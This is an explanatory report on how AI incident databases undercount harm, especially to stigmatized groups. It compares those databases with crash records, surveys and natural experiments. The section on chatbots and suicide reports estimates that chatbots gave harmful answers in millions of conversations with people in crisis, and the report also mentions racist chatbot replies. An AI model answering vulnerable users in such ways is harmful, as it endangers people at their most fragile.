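OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm could plausibly occur) and everything else. The monitor processes about 1,000 events a day and keeps 10 to 30. It adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles are likely to become separate entries, so one long-running story can be counted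 several times. OECD plans to accept public submissions and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

On December 5, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. Its newest entries covered a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and an investor's warning about human extinction, and two covered the same fall in the price of bitcoin. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor in September, removed the hazards, merged the duplicates, and found 6,129 incidents that were not already in AIID or AIAAIC.

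Automation makes the monitor much larger, but its entries still depend on journalists' reports. Automation can also lose information about who was harmed. A December 5 entry describes an 81-year-old man in Taiwan whom a scammer targeted with AI-generated photographs, but the monitor labels the affected party "General public". A researcher who used these labels to count harms to elderly people would miss this case.

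The monitor is better suited to measuring media attention, and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it this way. The paper sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing share. A theme can lose share even as the harm it covers grows. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be attracting more attention lately, yet they have fallen as a proportion of all AI news.

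### Checking the news against compulsory crash reports

To test a news-based database, a researcher needs a second record that does not depend on news. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) keeps one for self-driving cars. Every company that tests them on public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in AIID over 85 months. (The dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, make only 74 months, so either the dates or the count is wrong.)

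Each month, AIID had between zero and four incidents, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Because news takes time to appear, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, 0.199 at a two-month delay, was not statistically significant.

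They then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from the study of epidemics, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", first using AIID and then using the DMV reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

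A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. But the test was somewhat harsh, because AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV never had such a month, so the two sources could agree in 39 months at most, and kappa could not exceed about 0.40. Agreement was still poor in those 39 months, with 13 matches where chance would give about eight.

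At least part of the low correlation can also be explained without bias in AIID. Suppose California averaged eight collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and AIID included one in 13 of them at random. AIID would then be an unbiased sample, but its monthly counts would be so small that their correlation with the DMV series would be only about 0.45. The observed correlation of 0.123 is too low for chance to explain easily over 85 months. The two sources also covered different things. Abraham and colleagues describe removing Tesla crashes and incidents outside California only later in their analysis, which suggests that the AIID series in the comparison included them.

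Self-driving cars should be an easy case for a news-based database, because collisions are hard to miss, reporters like the subject, few companies are involved, and being hit by a robotaxi carries no stigma. If AIID cannot track these collisions month by month, there is little reason to trust it to track wrongful benefit decisions. But the correlation of 0.123 applies only to self-driving cars, and it measures whether monthly counts rise and fall together, not what share of incidents AIID includes. A database could include every serious crash and still correlate poorly with a record that contains many minor ones. The comparison also did not look at who was hurt, so it cannot show whether AIID misses more harm to some groups than to others.

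AIID did better when people who knew the industry read the entries. Abraham and colleagues picked out Waymo's first California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led to Cruise's withdrawal. The last two matched the start and end of the riskiest period in the DMV data. But they had the benefit of hindsight, and the companies' histories are well known. Few people know as much about the software a county uses to screen tenants or claimants.

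The DMV's mileage figures matter as much as its collision reports because they make it possible to calculate incident rates. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of AIID incidents stayed flat while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to decline, though the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Most automated decisions about stigmatized people have no public count equivalent to miles driven, so similar rates can't be calculated from public data.

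### Deepfakes and the quiet years

Abraham and colleagues applied similar methods to 296 deepfake incidents that AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. No regulator counts deepfakes, so they had nothing to check the results against. They used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for exposure, and adjusted for media attention with Google search data. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for all 43 remaining months. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

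They label the five years before the jump "dormant", but deepfakes were already harming women then. Deeptrace's count of pornographic deepfakes and the Telegram bot that made fake nudes both date from those years. AIID had few entries because few victims or journalists had produced separate stories for its contributors to find. Adjusting for exposure or media attention cannot restore incidents that nobody submitted.

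The explanation for the timing is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, more than a year later. They also show that the March 2022 date stays the same under many different model settings. The date is therefore a stable feature of the database, but this doesn't show that deepfakes became more harmful that month.

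### What the databases contain about who is harmed

*From Incidents to Insights* found that 34% of AIID incidents involve harm to vulnerable individuals, a label two researchers applied when someone was harmed because of a protected characteristic. Their examples include poor people whom a system affects disproportionately and elderly people whom scammers target. The category also includes schoolchildren. It is therefore much wider than stigmatized groups, and many of its members have parents or advocates who will complain for them.

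Researchers can also label an entry as harm to vulnerable people without any individual coming forward. When the Russian company Yandex released a chatbot that gave racist replies, the researchers counted harm to vulnerable people as well as to users. Anyone who typed a question could discover that problem, but an asylum seeker whose file an algorithm wrongly flagged would have to find out about the flag and then tell someone.

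A group can appear often in a database and still report very few of its harms. Suppose 10,000 harms occur and 100 of them become entries, of which 34 involve vulnerable people. These figures don't include how many of the 10,000 harms involved vulnerable people, so they fit a high reporting rate for that group as well as a low one.

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms to vulnerable people | 8,000 | 2,000 |
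| Entries about them | 34 | 34 |
| Their reporting rate | 0.43% | 1.7% |
| Harms to everyone else | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Entries about them | 66 | 66 |
| Their reporting rate | 3.3% | 0.83% |

In the first history, harms to vulnerable people are about one-eighth as likely as other harms to enter the database. In the second, they are twice as likely to enter it, but more than 98% of them are still missing. Only an independent count of harms could show which history is true. Without one, findings about particular identities are also ambiguous. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that harms in incident records vary with age, race, gender and political identity, but differences in either reporting or harm could produce such a pattern.

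Whether a harm is reported can also depend on whether the person harmed was using the system. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed someone other than the user. They contrast this with an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, in which the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. When a bystander is harmed, the user knows about the harmful picture or text but is often the one causing the harm. The bystander may never learn that it exists, and has no account with the company through which to complain.

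*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* examines 1,331 cases involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. About a third (447) involve sexualization and sexual exploitation, compared with 79 for addiction or compulsive use and 36 for emotional distress. The study cautions that this ranking reflects which harms become public, since dependency on a chatbot develops privately and seldom produces a single event to report.

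The study listed stigmatization and marginalization among the possible harms to an individual child but assigned no case to either. Children may still have suffered them, because each case received only one code for harm to the individual. A girl whose classmates shunned her after a fake nude circulated would appear under sexualization. Even a careful reader of news reports may therefore be unable to measure stigma as a separate harm. The study also did not record whether each case first surfaced through a journalist, a regulator, a school or a platform, and it recommends that future versions do so. This record would also be useful for stigmatized groups, since it would show which routes they never use.

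Companies contribute almost nothing to these records. By 2025, AIID's editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* found that only five were official statements from the developer or the organisation using the system. The study also found tentative evidence that a company's response may depend on who was harmed. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organisation, but it answered the public outcry over its racist chatbot Tay with a blog post.

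### Failed chatbot conversations about suicide

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 2.4 million failed US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024. Their comparison of the databases with company data is the most detailed of its kind. They repeated the estimate for 2025, so readers can compare the trends as well.

Mengesha and colleagues start from the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of these users are in the United States. Dividing the number of US users by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, which fell from roughly 75% to 60%, gives the number of people in the US who use any chatbot each week, which was 34 million at the start and 243 million at the end. Mengesha and colleagues then multiply the 34 million users in January 2024 by 0.15%, a figure OpenAI published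 in October 2025, to get about 51,000 conversations a week.

Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the share of these conversations that went wrong. They used OpenAI's published test results, which showed how often different models gave "undesired" answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They put the failure rate at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The first three rows below are totals across the months.

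| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations the chatbot handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |

Exposure tripled while failures grew by a factor of about 1.7, so failures per conversation fell to about 1.7/3, or 0.57, of the 2024 level. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7.) On this estimate, each conversation had become safer even though total failures rose. Someone who saw only the sixfold increase in AIID might conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to people in crisis.

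Of the 12 entries for 2025, six describe individual people, three describe safety tests, and three are general stories, one of them about OpenAI's statistics on suicidal users. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for that year, but only three distinct cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed general stories and duplicates. As with the 2024 figures, the entries and the estimate count different things, so dividing one by the other would not give a reporting rate.

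The apparent improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of failures by multiplying the number of conversations by a failure rate from the company's tests, so the fall from 60% to 33% reflects only those test results, averaged over the year. They had no test results for models older than GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. Their simulation, which used rough guesses about the size of the errors, gave a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining 32% of runs, the trend was too weak to classify.

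The estimate also doesn't distinguish between groups of users, so it cannot show whether chatbots fail gay teenagers or people with psychiatric diagnoses more often than others. It may understate harm on companion apps, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. Still, it gives a rough figure for a harm that few people would report. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that researchers need surveys and data from the companies to study harms this private.

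### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting duties could in principle fill some of these gaps because they do not require a victim to speak to the press. The main AI-specific rules are below.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | August 2026 in the original Act |
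| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone may complain, but nobody has to | Breaches of the Act | National market surveillance authorities | August 2026 in the original Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
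| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State government | January 2027 |

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones. This excludes industry-specific rules, such as California's for self-driving cars.

Article 73 is the most relevant to stigmatized groups because the Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in welfare, policing, migration, hiring and credit. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A benefits algorithm that unlawfully discriminated could meet the last condition.

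The provider usually has 15 days to report after it or the organisation using the system becomes aware of a serious incident. It must also have established that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The duty therefore mainly makes companies disclose what they already know. Harm that nobody has noticed and connected to the software goes unreported.

Nobody will be able to judge how well Article 73 works for some time, either. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even on the original timetable, authorities would have had only four months of reports by December 2026. Reports under Articles 73 and 55 go to different bodies, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. Researchers may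 therefore be unable to compare these reports with AIID the way Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV's records.

The American laws mainly cover disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A frontier model is one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. Smaller harms count only in special circumstances, such as when a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. Mengesha and colleagues describe the RAISE Act as similarly limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. Robodebt, MiDAS and the wrongful arrests would fall outside SB 53 because none involved a frontier model. A suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT would involve a frontier model, but a single death of this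 kind would not normally qualify.

Many harms to marginalized people also fall below the European threshold or outside its categories. A payment company's software might close a sex worker's account, or a chatbot might give a gay teenager advice that exposes him to his parents. Neither system is clearly high-risk under the Act, and the person affected may not have suffered serious harm to health. If the software closed 10,000 accounts, the total harm would be large, but each closure might still be too small to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* adds that EU reports lack details, such as an age band, that are needed to identify incidents involving children. Similar fields for stigmatized groups would be harder to add, because recording someone's immigration status or HIV infection would create a new risk of exposure.

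US securities law imposes an older and broader duty. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including those from their AI. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved to test how well these disclosures cover actual harm. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as security flaws and malfunctions, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

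Those figures overstate how well companies disclose risks, because a general sentence about the dangers of AI could count as disclosure. Some discrimination and privacy incidents did match a disclosed risk, which Allmendinger and colleagues attribute to victims' ability to hold the company to account. If they are right, people who cannot afford a lawyer or are afraid to appear in court will have less influence on what companies disclose. Government agencies do not file with the commission, so the duty does not cover most of the welfare and policing systems that stigmatized people encounter.

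Article 85 is the only rule in the table designed for members of the public. The complainant does not have to be the person harmed, so a charity could complain about a system on behalf of clients who want to stay anonymous. But the charity would have to allege a breach of the Act, and evidence that the system had hurt people would not be enough alone. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle anyone to compensation.

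## Surveys and natural experiments on who does not report, and why

Calculating a reporting rate requires the total number of incidents, but an incident database contains only those that were reported. To estimate the total, researchers can ask a sample of people what has happened to them and whether they told anyone. They can also track how reports change after an event, such as a police scandal, that might make people less willing to come forward. Most of this evidence concerns crime and discrimination, but several recent surveys have asked victims of sexual deepfakes whether they told anyone.

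### Hate crime in the United States

For the National Crime Victimization Survey, the US Census Bureau interviews everyone aged 12 or over in a representative sample of households every six months for three and a half years. Interviewers ask about crimes in the previous six months, including those that nobody reported to the police. *Hate Crime Victimization, 2005–2019* (Kena and Thompson, 2021) used the answers to count hate crimes. A crime qualified if the victim thought bias had motivated it and the offender had used hate language or left hate symbols, or if the police had confirmed the bias.

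| Yearly average, 2010–19 | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Hate crimes that people described to interviewers | 243,770 | 100% |
| Reported to the police | 107,850 | 44% |
| Confirmed by the police as hate crimes, according to victims | 13,850 | 5.7% |
| Victims in the FBI's hate crime statistics | 7,830 | 3.2% |

More than half of the crimes never reached the police, and an even larger share of those that did were missing from the FBI's count. If every victim had gone to the police and nothing else had changed, the FBI would have counted about 17,700 victims a year, or 7% of the total. The two sources do not match perfectly, because the FBI also counts murders and crimes against businesses, and it requires evidence of bias that some victims' accounts would not meet. Still, more reporting by victims would not have been enough to make the FBI's count accurate.

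Victims were more likely to report serious crimes. In 2015–19 they reported 68% of aggravated assaults, 56% of simple assaults and 35% of burglaries. They reported 54% of hate crimes of all kinds over the same period, so the 44% average for the decade implies that they reported only about 35% in 2010–14. The number of hate crimes barely changed between the two periods, but the number reported to the police rose by about half. Sampling error makes the size of that rise uncertain, but anyone relying on police reports could have mistaken it for an increase in hate crime itself.

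Victims reported 57% of violent hate crimes in 2015–19, compared with about 41% of all violent crimes in 2019 in the same survey. Strangers commit a larger share of the hate crimes, which may make them easier to report than violence by a partner or relative. Hate crime victims also don't represent stigmatized groups well, since 56% of the victims of violent hate crimes in 2010–19 were white. Still, the comparison is evidence against a general rule that people report less when prejudice motivates the harm.

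The survey also asked people who had not reported a violent hate crime for their most important reason.

| Main reason for not reporting | Share |
|---|---|
| Dealt with it another way | 38% |
| Police could not or would not help | 23% |
| Not important enough | 16% |
| Other, inconvenient, or no single main reason | 14% |
| Fear of reprisal | 5% |

The 5% understates fear because Kena and Thompson grouped 19 possible answers into a few categories. "Police could not or would not help" includes people who thought the police would cause trouble for them and people whose attacker was a police officer, along with people who thought the police were inefficient, lacked proof, or could not identify the offender. "Dealt with it another way" includes people who reported the crime to another official, such as a security guard or a head teacher.

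### Discrimination in the European Union

Being refused a flat or a job is more like an automated decision than an assault is, and people report it far less often. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) surveyed LGBTI people in 30 countries in 2019. According to CGTN's *LGBTI in Europe still face frequent discrimination, violence* (2020), only 11% of those in the EU had reported the most recent discrimination against them. The highest rate was 19%, in Luxembourg and Italy. When asked why they had not reported it, 41% said that nothing would happen or change, and 33% said that it was not worth reporting because "it happens all the time". Others did not trust the authorities, expected them not to take the complaint seriously, or felt intimidated by the person responsible.

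Respondents who gave the second most common answer had noticed the discrimination and knew it was wrong, but it was too familiar to seem worth a complaint. The shipyard workers similarly regarded breathing trouble as a normal part of the job. A record that depends on people finding an event remarkable will be least complete where the harm is most frequent.

More than 100,000 people answered when FRA repeated the survey a few years later, according to its press release *Harassment and violence against LGBTIQ people on the rise* (2024). The blog My So Called Gay Life puts the share who reported incidents at one in ten, so little had changed. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the question asked whether the respondent or anyone else had complained to any organisation or institution. That wording would include a friend's complaint to a charity, so it is harder to explain the low figure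 by saying that people complained somewhere other than the police.

FRA interviewed 25,515 immigrants and members of ethnic minorities across the EU for its *Second European Union Minorities and Discrimination Survey* (2017). About 12% of those who had experienced discrimination had reported the latest incident. The LGBTIQ surveys were open to anyone who found them online, so their respondents may have been unusually confident or well connected. This survey recruited people differently and mostly interviewed them face to face, but the reporting rate was nearly the same.

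These surveys show low reporting rates for discrimination, but they give no comparable rate for people outside the groups surveyed. A straight white man who loses a job because of his age may be just as unlikely to complain. To show that underreporting differs between groups, a survey has to ask people inside and outside the stigmatized groups about the same kind of harm.

### Sexual deepfakes and other image abuse

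Surveys about intimate images taken, faked or shared without consent are more closely related to AI harm. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023, using panels run by the polling company YouGov. They asked about five acts, including digitally altering a picture to make the person appear nude or in a sexual situation. About 8% said someone had altered a picture of them in this way, and 22.6% reported at least one of the five acts. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 38.5% reported at least one, compared with 20.5% of other respondents.

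The survey did not rely on complaints, and it found that a stigmatized group had nearly twice the rate of harm. Umbach and colleagues suggest that discrimination, heavier use of online dating and threats to reveal someone's sexuality may explain the difference.

They then asked the victims what they had done about their most significant experience.

| Response | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Reported it to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine | 38.8% |
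| Told someone but made no formal report | 14.3% |
| Told nobody | 30.9% |
| Preferred not to answer | 15.9% |

The reporting rate in the last row is uncertain because some people declined to answer. It would be 39% if none of them had reported the abuse and about 55% if all of them had. People who won't say in an anonymous survey whether they reported abuse seem unlikely to have told the police, so the true rate is probably closer to 39%.

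Some victims explained in their own words why they did not report. A Mexican man kept quiet "so as not to be seen as weak", and a Danish woman was embarrassed and did not want others to see the picture. A Dutch woman believed she could do nothing because nobody had posted the image online. Others thought the event was trivial. Among 274 people who used a free-text box to describe the harm, 74% wrote that the event had not affected them, though the questionnaire offered no other way to answer "no impact".

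Umbach and colleagues do not report whether LGBTQ+ victims were less likely to make a formal report, but they cite an earlier study by Brighi and colleagues in which 43.9% of victims had told nobody. The figure was higher for sexual minorities. Embarrassment was the most common reason. This is some of the clearest evidence in these surveys that a stigmatized group stays silent more often about the same kind of harm, but it covers telling anyone, including friends, rather than formal reporting alone.

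Two surveys asked specifically about deepfakes and whom the victims told. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the US child-protection charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, and 82 said someone had made a fake nude of them. Of those 82, 48% blocked the person responsible, 35% reported them to a platform, 34% told a parent or another trusted relative, 23% told their school and 21% went to the police. With so few victims, the police figure could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low.

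Thorn also asked young people who had not been victims what they would do if they were. Of these, 53% expected to go to the police and 62% expected to tell a parent or trusted relative. Surveys that ask people whether they would report an AI harm may therefore overestimate the reporting rate by a wide margin. The comparison is not exact, since victims may differ from other young people in ways that affect whom they trust.

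A British survey found much more reporting. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Jacob Paul of the radio station LBC reports that 7% had appeared in a sexual deepfake and that 51% of those had told the police. But when the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) publicized the survey, it also cited data from the Revenge Porn Helpline, where only 4% of the people who reported abuse to the helpline had also reported it to the police.

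These figures have different denominators. The helpline's callers had already chosen another source of help, some perhaps because they did not want to involve the police, so its figure may understate how often victims report. The survey may overstate it. Only about 119 of the 1,700 respondents (7%) said they were victims, and when a survey asks about something rare, a few careless answers can make up much of the total. Suppose that 34 of the 119 were real victims, 7 of whom went to the police, and that the other 85 clicked at random. About half of those 85 would also have said they went to the police, and the survey would show a reporting rate of about 42% when the true rate was 21%. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the 7% is well above the 1.2% that an earlier survey by Umbach and other colleagues found for deepfake nudes.

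Desroches and colleagues also found that only 14% of respondents knew the current law on deepfakes. Most thought that having a phone stolen was more harmful than a sexual deepfake, which may lead victims to expect that the police will not take them seriously. That expectation is sometimes accurate. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* (2026), by the domestic abuse charity Refuge, describes officers telling women that the police could act only once someone had shared the images, even though threatening to share them is already an offence.

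Thorn surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in late 2025 for *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). One in five of those who had experienced a sexual interaction online told nobody, and fear of shame and judgement had grown as a reason for staying silent. Some 15% asked an AI tool for advice after such an experience. Chatbot companies may therefore hold accounts of harm that children have not shared with any parent, school or police officer.

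### A police beating in Milwaukee

A natural experiment observes what people do, so it doesn't depend, as surveys do, on what they are willing to tell an interviewer. In October 2004, white off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed black man. His injuries were too numerous to describe in writing, so the hospital doctor photographed them. The public learned of the beating on February 6, 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put one of the photographs on its front page.

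Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, examined whether people then stopped calling 911 about crime. They counted the calls each week in 596 neighbourhoods, with about 1,000 residents each, from March 2004 to December 2005. Their method, an interrupted time series, estimates the trend before an event and compares what followed with a continuation of that trend. In simplified form, the model was

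log(expected calls per resident) = neighbourhood + month + *a* × week + *b* × after + *c* × weeks since story + *d* × (weeks since story)² + recorded crime

Here "after" is 0 before the story and 1 afterwards, and "weeks since story" stays at 0 until publication. The terms *b*, *c* and *d* let the model fit a sudden drop in calls, a gradual decline and a recovery. Setting all three to zero gives the predicted number of calls each week without the story. Subtracting each week's fitted number from this prediction gives the number of missing calls that week.

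Residents made about 110,000 calls in the year, about 22,200 fewer than expected, so roughly one expected call in six was not made. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the loss. Calls about traffic accidents, which should not depend on trust in the police, rose over the same period, so a general fall in 911 calls does not explain the result. Desmond and colleagues also found declines after a less severe beating in Milwaukee and a police shooting in New York, but not after a police shooting in California.

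In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), Michael Zoorob disputed the main finding. The result depended on one very unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story. An extreme value at the end of a series can greatly change a fitted curve because there are no later data to constrain it, and this model used the whole curve to estimate the missing calls. Without that week, Zoorob found no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violence. He also found no decline in black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the whole city when he used methods that focused on the weeks around the story.

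In their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) agreed with Zoorob that the outlier needed scrutiny. They also discussed temperature and season. Calls peak in summer and slump in winter, and the story broke in early February. If calls would normally have risen in the following weeks, a flat line in the raw data could hide a decline. The story could therefore still have had some effect, but the figure of 22,200 is too fragile to use as a measure of how far a scandal suppresses reporting.

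The results of multi-city studies also conflict. *Police Legitimacy and Citizen Coproduction* (2020) examined 25 well-publicized cases of police brutality in 22 US cities. It compared changes in those cities with changes elsewhere and found little evidence that 911 calls fell. Brown University's *The Ripple Effects of Police Violence on Community Reporting* describes a study that used gunshot detectors in 13 cities. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, the detectors recorded more shots while residents made fewer 911 calls.

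Unlike the Milwaukee data, the gunshot study includes a measure of harm that doesn't depend on reporting, because microphones count shots whether or not anyone calls. In Milwaukee, a fall in 911 calls could mean less crime or less reporting, and Desmond and colleagues could adjust only for crimes in police records, many of which depend on someone calling. An article in City Journal objects that a similar study may have detected a fall in police activity instead of a fall in trust. If officers withdrew from the streets, shootings could increase and calls per gunshot could drop without residents becoming less willing to call. An independent count of harm helps to show that the reporting rate has changed, but separate evidence is needed to show why.

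### Changes in immigration enforcement

Fear of deportation gives people a more specific reason to avoid the police than a scandal does, and governments change that risk on known dates. Elisa Jácome (2022), in *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting*, studied a 2015 federal policy that concentrated enforcement on immigrants convicted of serious crimes. In Dallas, where police records include the ethnicity of the person who reports a crime, Hispanic people reported 10% more violent and property crimes after the change.

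A rise in reports could also mean a rise in crime, so this result has the same weakness as the Milwaukee study. Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024), in *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety*, dealt with this problem by using the national crime survey, which asks victims directly. They studied the opposite kind of change, a programme called Secure Communities that began in 2008 and checked arrested people's fingerprints against immigration records. Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes to the police, and more Hispanic people became victims. These two effects offset each other, so the total number of reported crimes did not change.

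As in the invented example of groups A and B, more harm and less reporting cancelled out here. From police statistics alone, the programme would have seemed to make no difference to victims. The policy put only people without legal status at risk, but the survey recorded ethnicity rather than legal status, so the effect on undocumented people was probably larger than the average for all Hispanic victims.

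### Reasons for silence

Studies of medicine safety have classified why clinicians do not report side effects, but the people harmed have somewhat different reasons. The surveys and natural experiments measure some of these reasons much better than others.

| Reason | Evidence | How well measured | Peculiar to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting nothing to happen | 41% in the 2019 EU survey; much of the 23% who thought US police could not or would not help | Best | No |
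| Not seeing the event as a harm, or as one worth reporting | 16% of unreported violent hate crimes; 33% in the EU survey | Fairly well | No |
| Shame | Embarrassment as the main reason in Brighi's study; Thorn's yearly surveys | Fairly well, for sexual harm | No |
| Fear of exposure or punishment | 5% gave fear of reprisal; changes after immigration policies | Poorly by asking, better by observing | No |
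| Dependence on the body complained of | Included within broader answers | Poorly | No |
| Cost or language | Inconvenience, included in the 14% "other" | Poorly | No |
| Not knowing that an algorithm decided | Individual cases, such as Kimberlee Williams's | Hardly at all | Yes |

People who don't report most often say they expected nothing to happen, partly because that reason is easy to admit. A man who fears deportation, or who depends on the official he would have to accuse, can tell an interviewer that complaining is pointless without revealing anything about himself. The US crime survey makes this worse by recording only the most important reason. The immigration studies are valuable because they found that reporting changed when the danger changed, without relying on anyone to admit being afraid.

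Reasons for not reporting can also combine. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, people who had taken any of the listed actions were more likely to call it unhelpful than helpful. A victim who has heard this from others may decide that a small chance of having the picture removed is not worth the embarrassment of showing it to a stranger. Asking her whether shame or pessimism kept her silent would be misleading, since either alone might not have stopped her.

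Only the last reason in the table is specific to AI, and victims cannot give it in a survey because they do not know that software was involved. To measure how often people are unaware of an automated decision, researchers would need to sample people from an agency's decision records and ask each one how they think the agency decided.

AI probably also strengthens some of the ordinary reasons for not reporting. The survey category "police could not or would not help" includes lack of proof, and a tenant rejected by a screening model has less proof than most crime victims. Having to hand over a conversation log adds to the fear of exposure for people who complain about a chatbot. These surveys don't measure either effect.

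### People whom surveys also miss

The people least likely to report a harm are often the least likely to answer a survey about it. The US crime survey covers people in ordinary households, which leaves out prisoners and people sleeping on the street. Thorn recruited 13- to 17-year-olds through their parents or carers, who had to consent, which would exclude many teenagers with something to hide from their families. Umbach and colleagues rightly avoided countries where answering their questions might be dangerous, but they therefore have no data from the places where underreporting is likely to be greatest.

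This pushes estimates of the reporting rate upwards. If a survey can reach a share *s* of the people harmed, then

true reporting rate = *s* × (rate among people reached) + (1 − *s*) × (rate among people missed)

Suppose 1,000 people are harmed and a survey can reach 600 of them. If 20% of those 600 file a report and only 2% of the other 400 do, there are 128 reports. The true reporting rate is 12.8%, but the survey finds 20%. An analyst who divides the 128 reports by 20% to correct for underreporting will estimate 640 harmed people and miss the other 360. This is still better than taking the 128 reports at face value, but it accounts for only 40 of the 400 people the survey could not reach.

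Reporting rates are an unreliable measure of distrust. Some people who told nobody about image abuse did not mind what had happened, and many victims of hate crime had settled the matter privately. Distrustful people may also report often when they have no alternative. Desmond and colleagues cite a survey by Bobo and Thompson in which 93% of black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would call the police about a burglary. Only 35% of the black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of the white respondents. In Milwaukee, black neighbourhoods made more than three times as many 911 calls about crime each week as white ones. Burglary victims have nobody else to call, but people harmed by a chatbot or a benefits algorithm can usually say nothing and try to manage without it.

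## Underreporting of medicine side effects and its effect on safety signals

Medicine regulators have relied on passive reporting for decades, and researchers have often measured how many side effects go unreported. Britain set up its national scheme, Yellow Card, in the 1960s after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Regulators know they receive reports of only a small fraction of side effects, so they use statistical tests that can detect a dangerous drug despite the missing reports. These tests work much better with some kinds of underreporting than with others.

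### How side-effect reports work

Clinical trials are usually too small and too short to find rare side effects, so regulators also need reports from ordinary use. In the United States, a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects a side effect can report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the manufacturer. Doctors and patients are not required to report, but a manufacturer that receives a report must pass it on to the FDA. In 2026 the FDA began merging seven databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year, into one public system.

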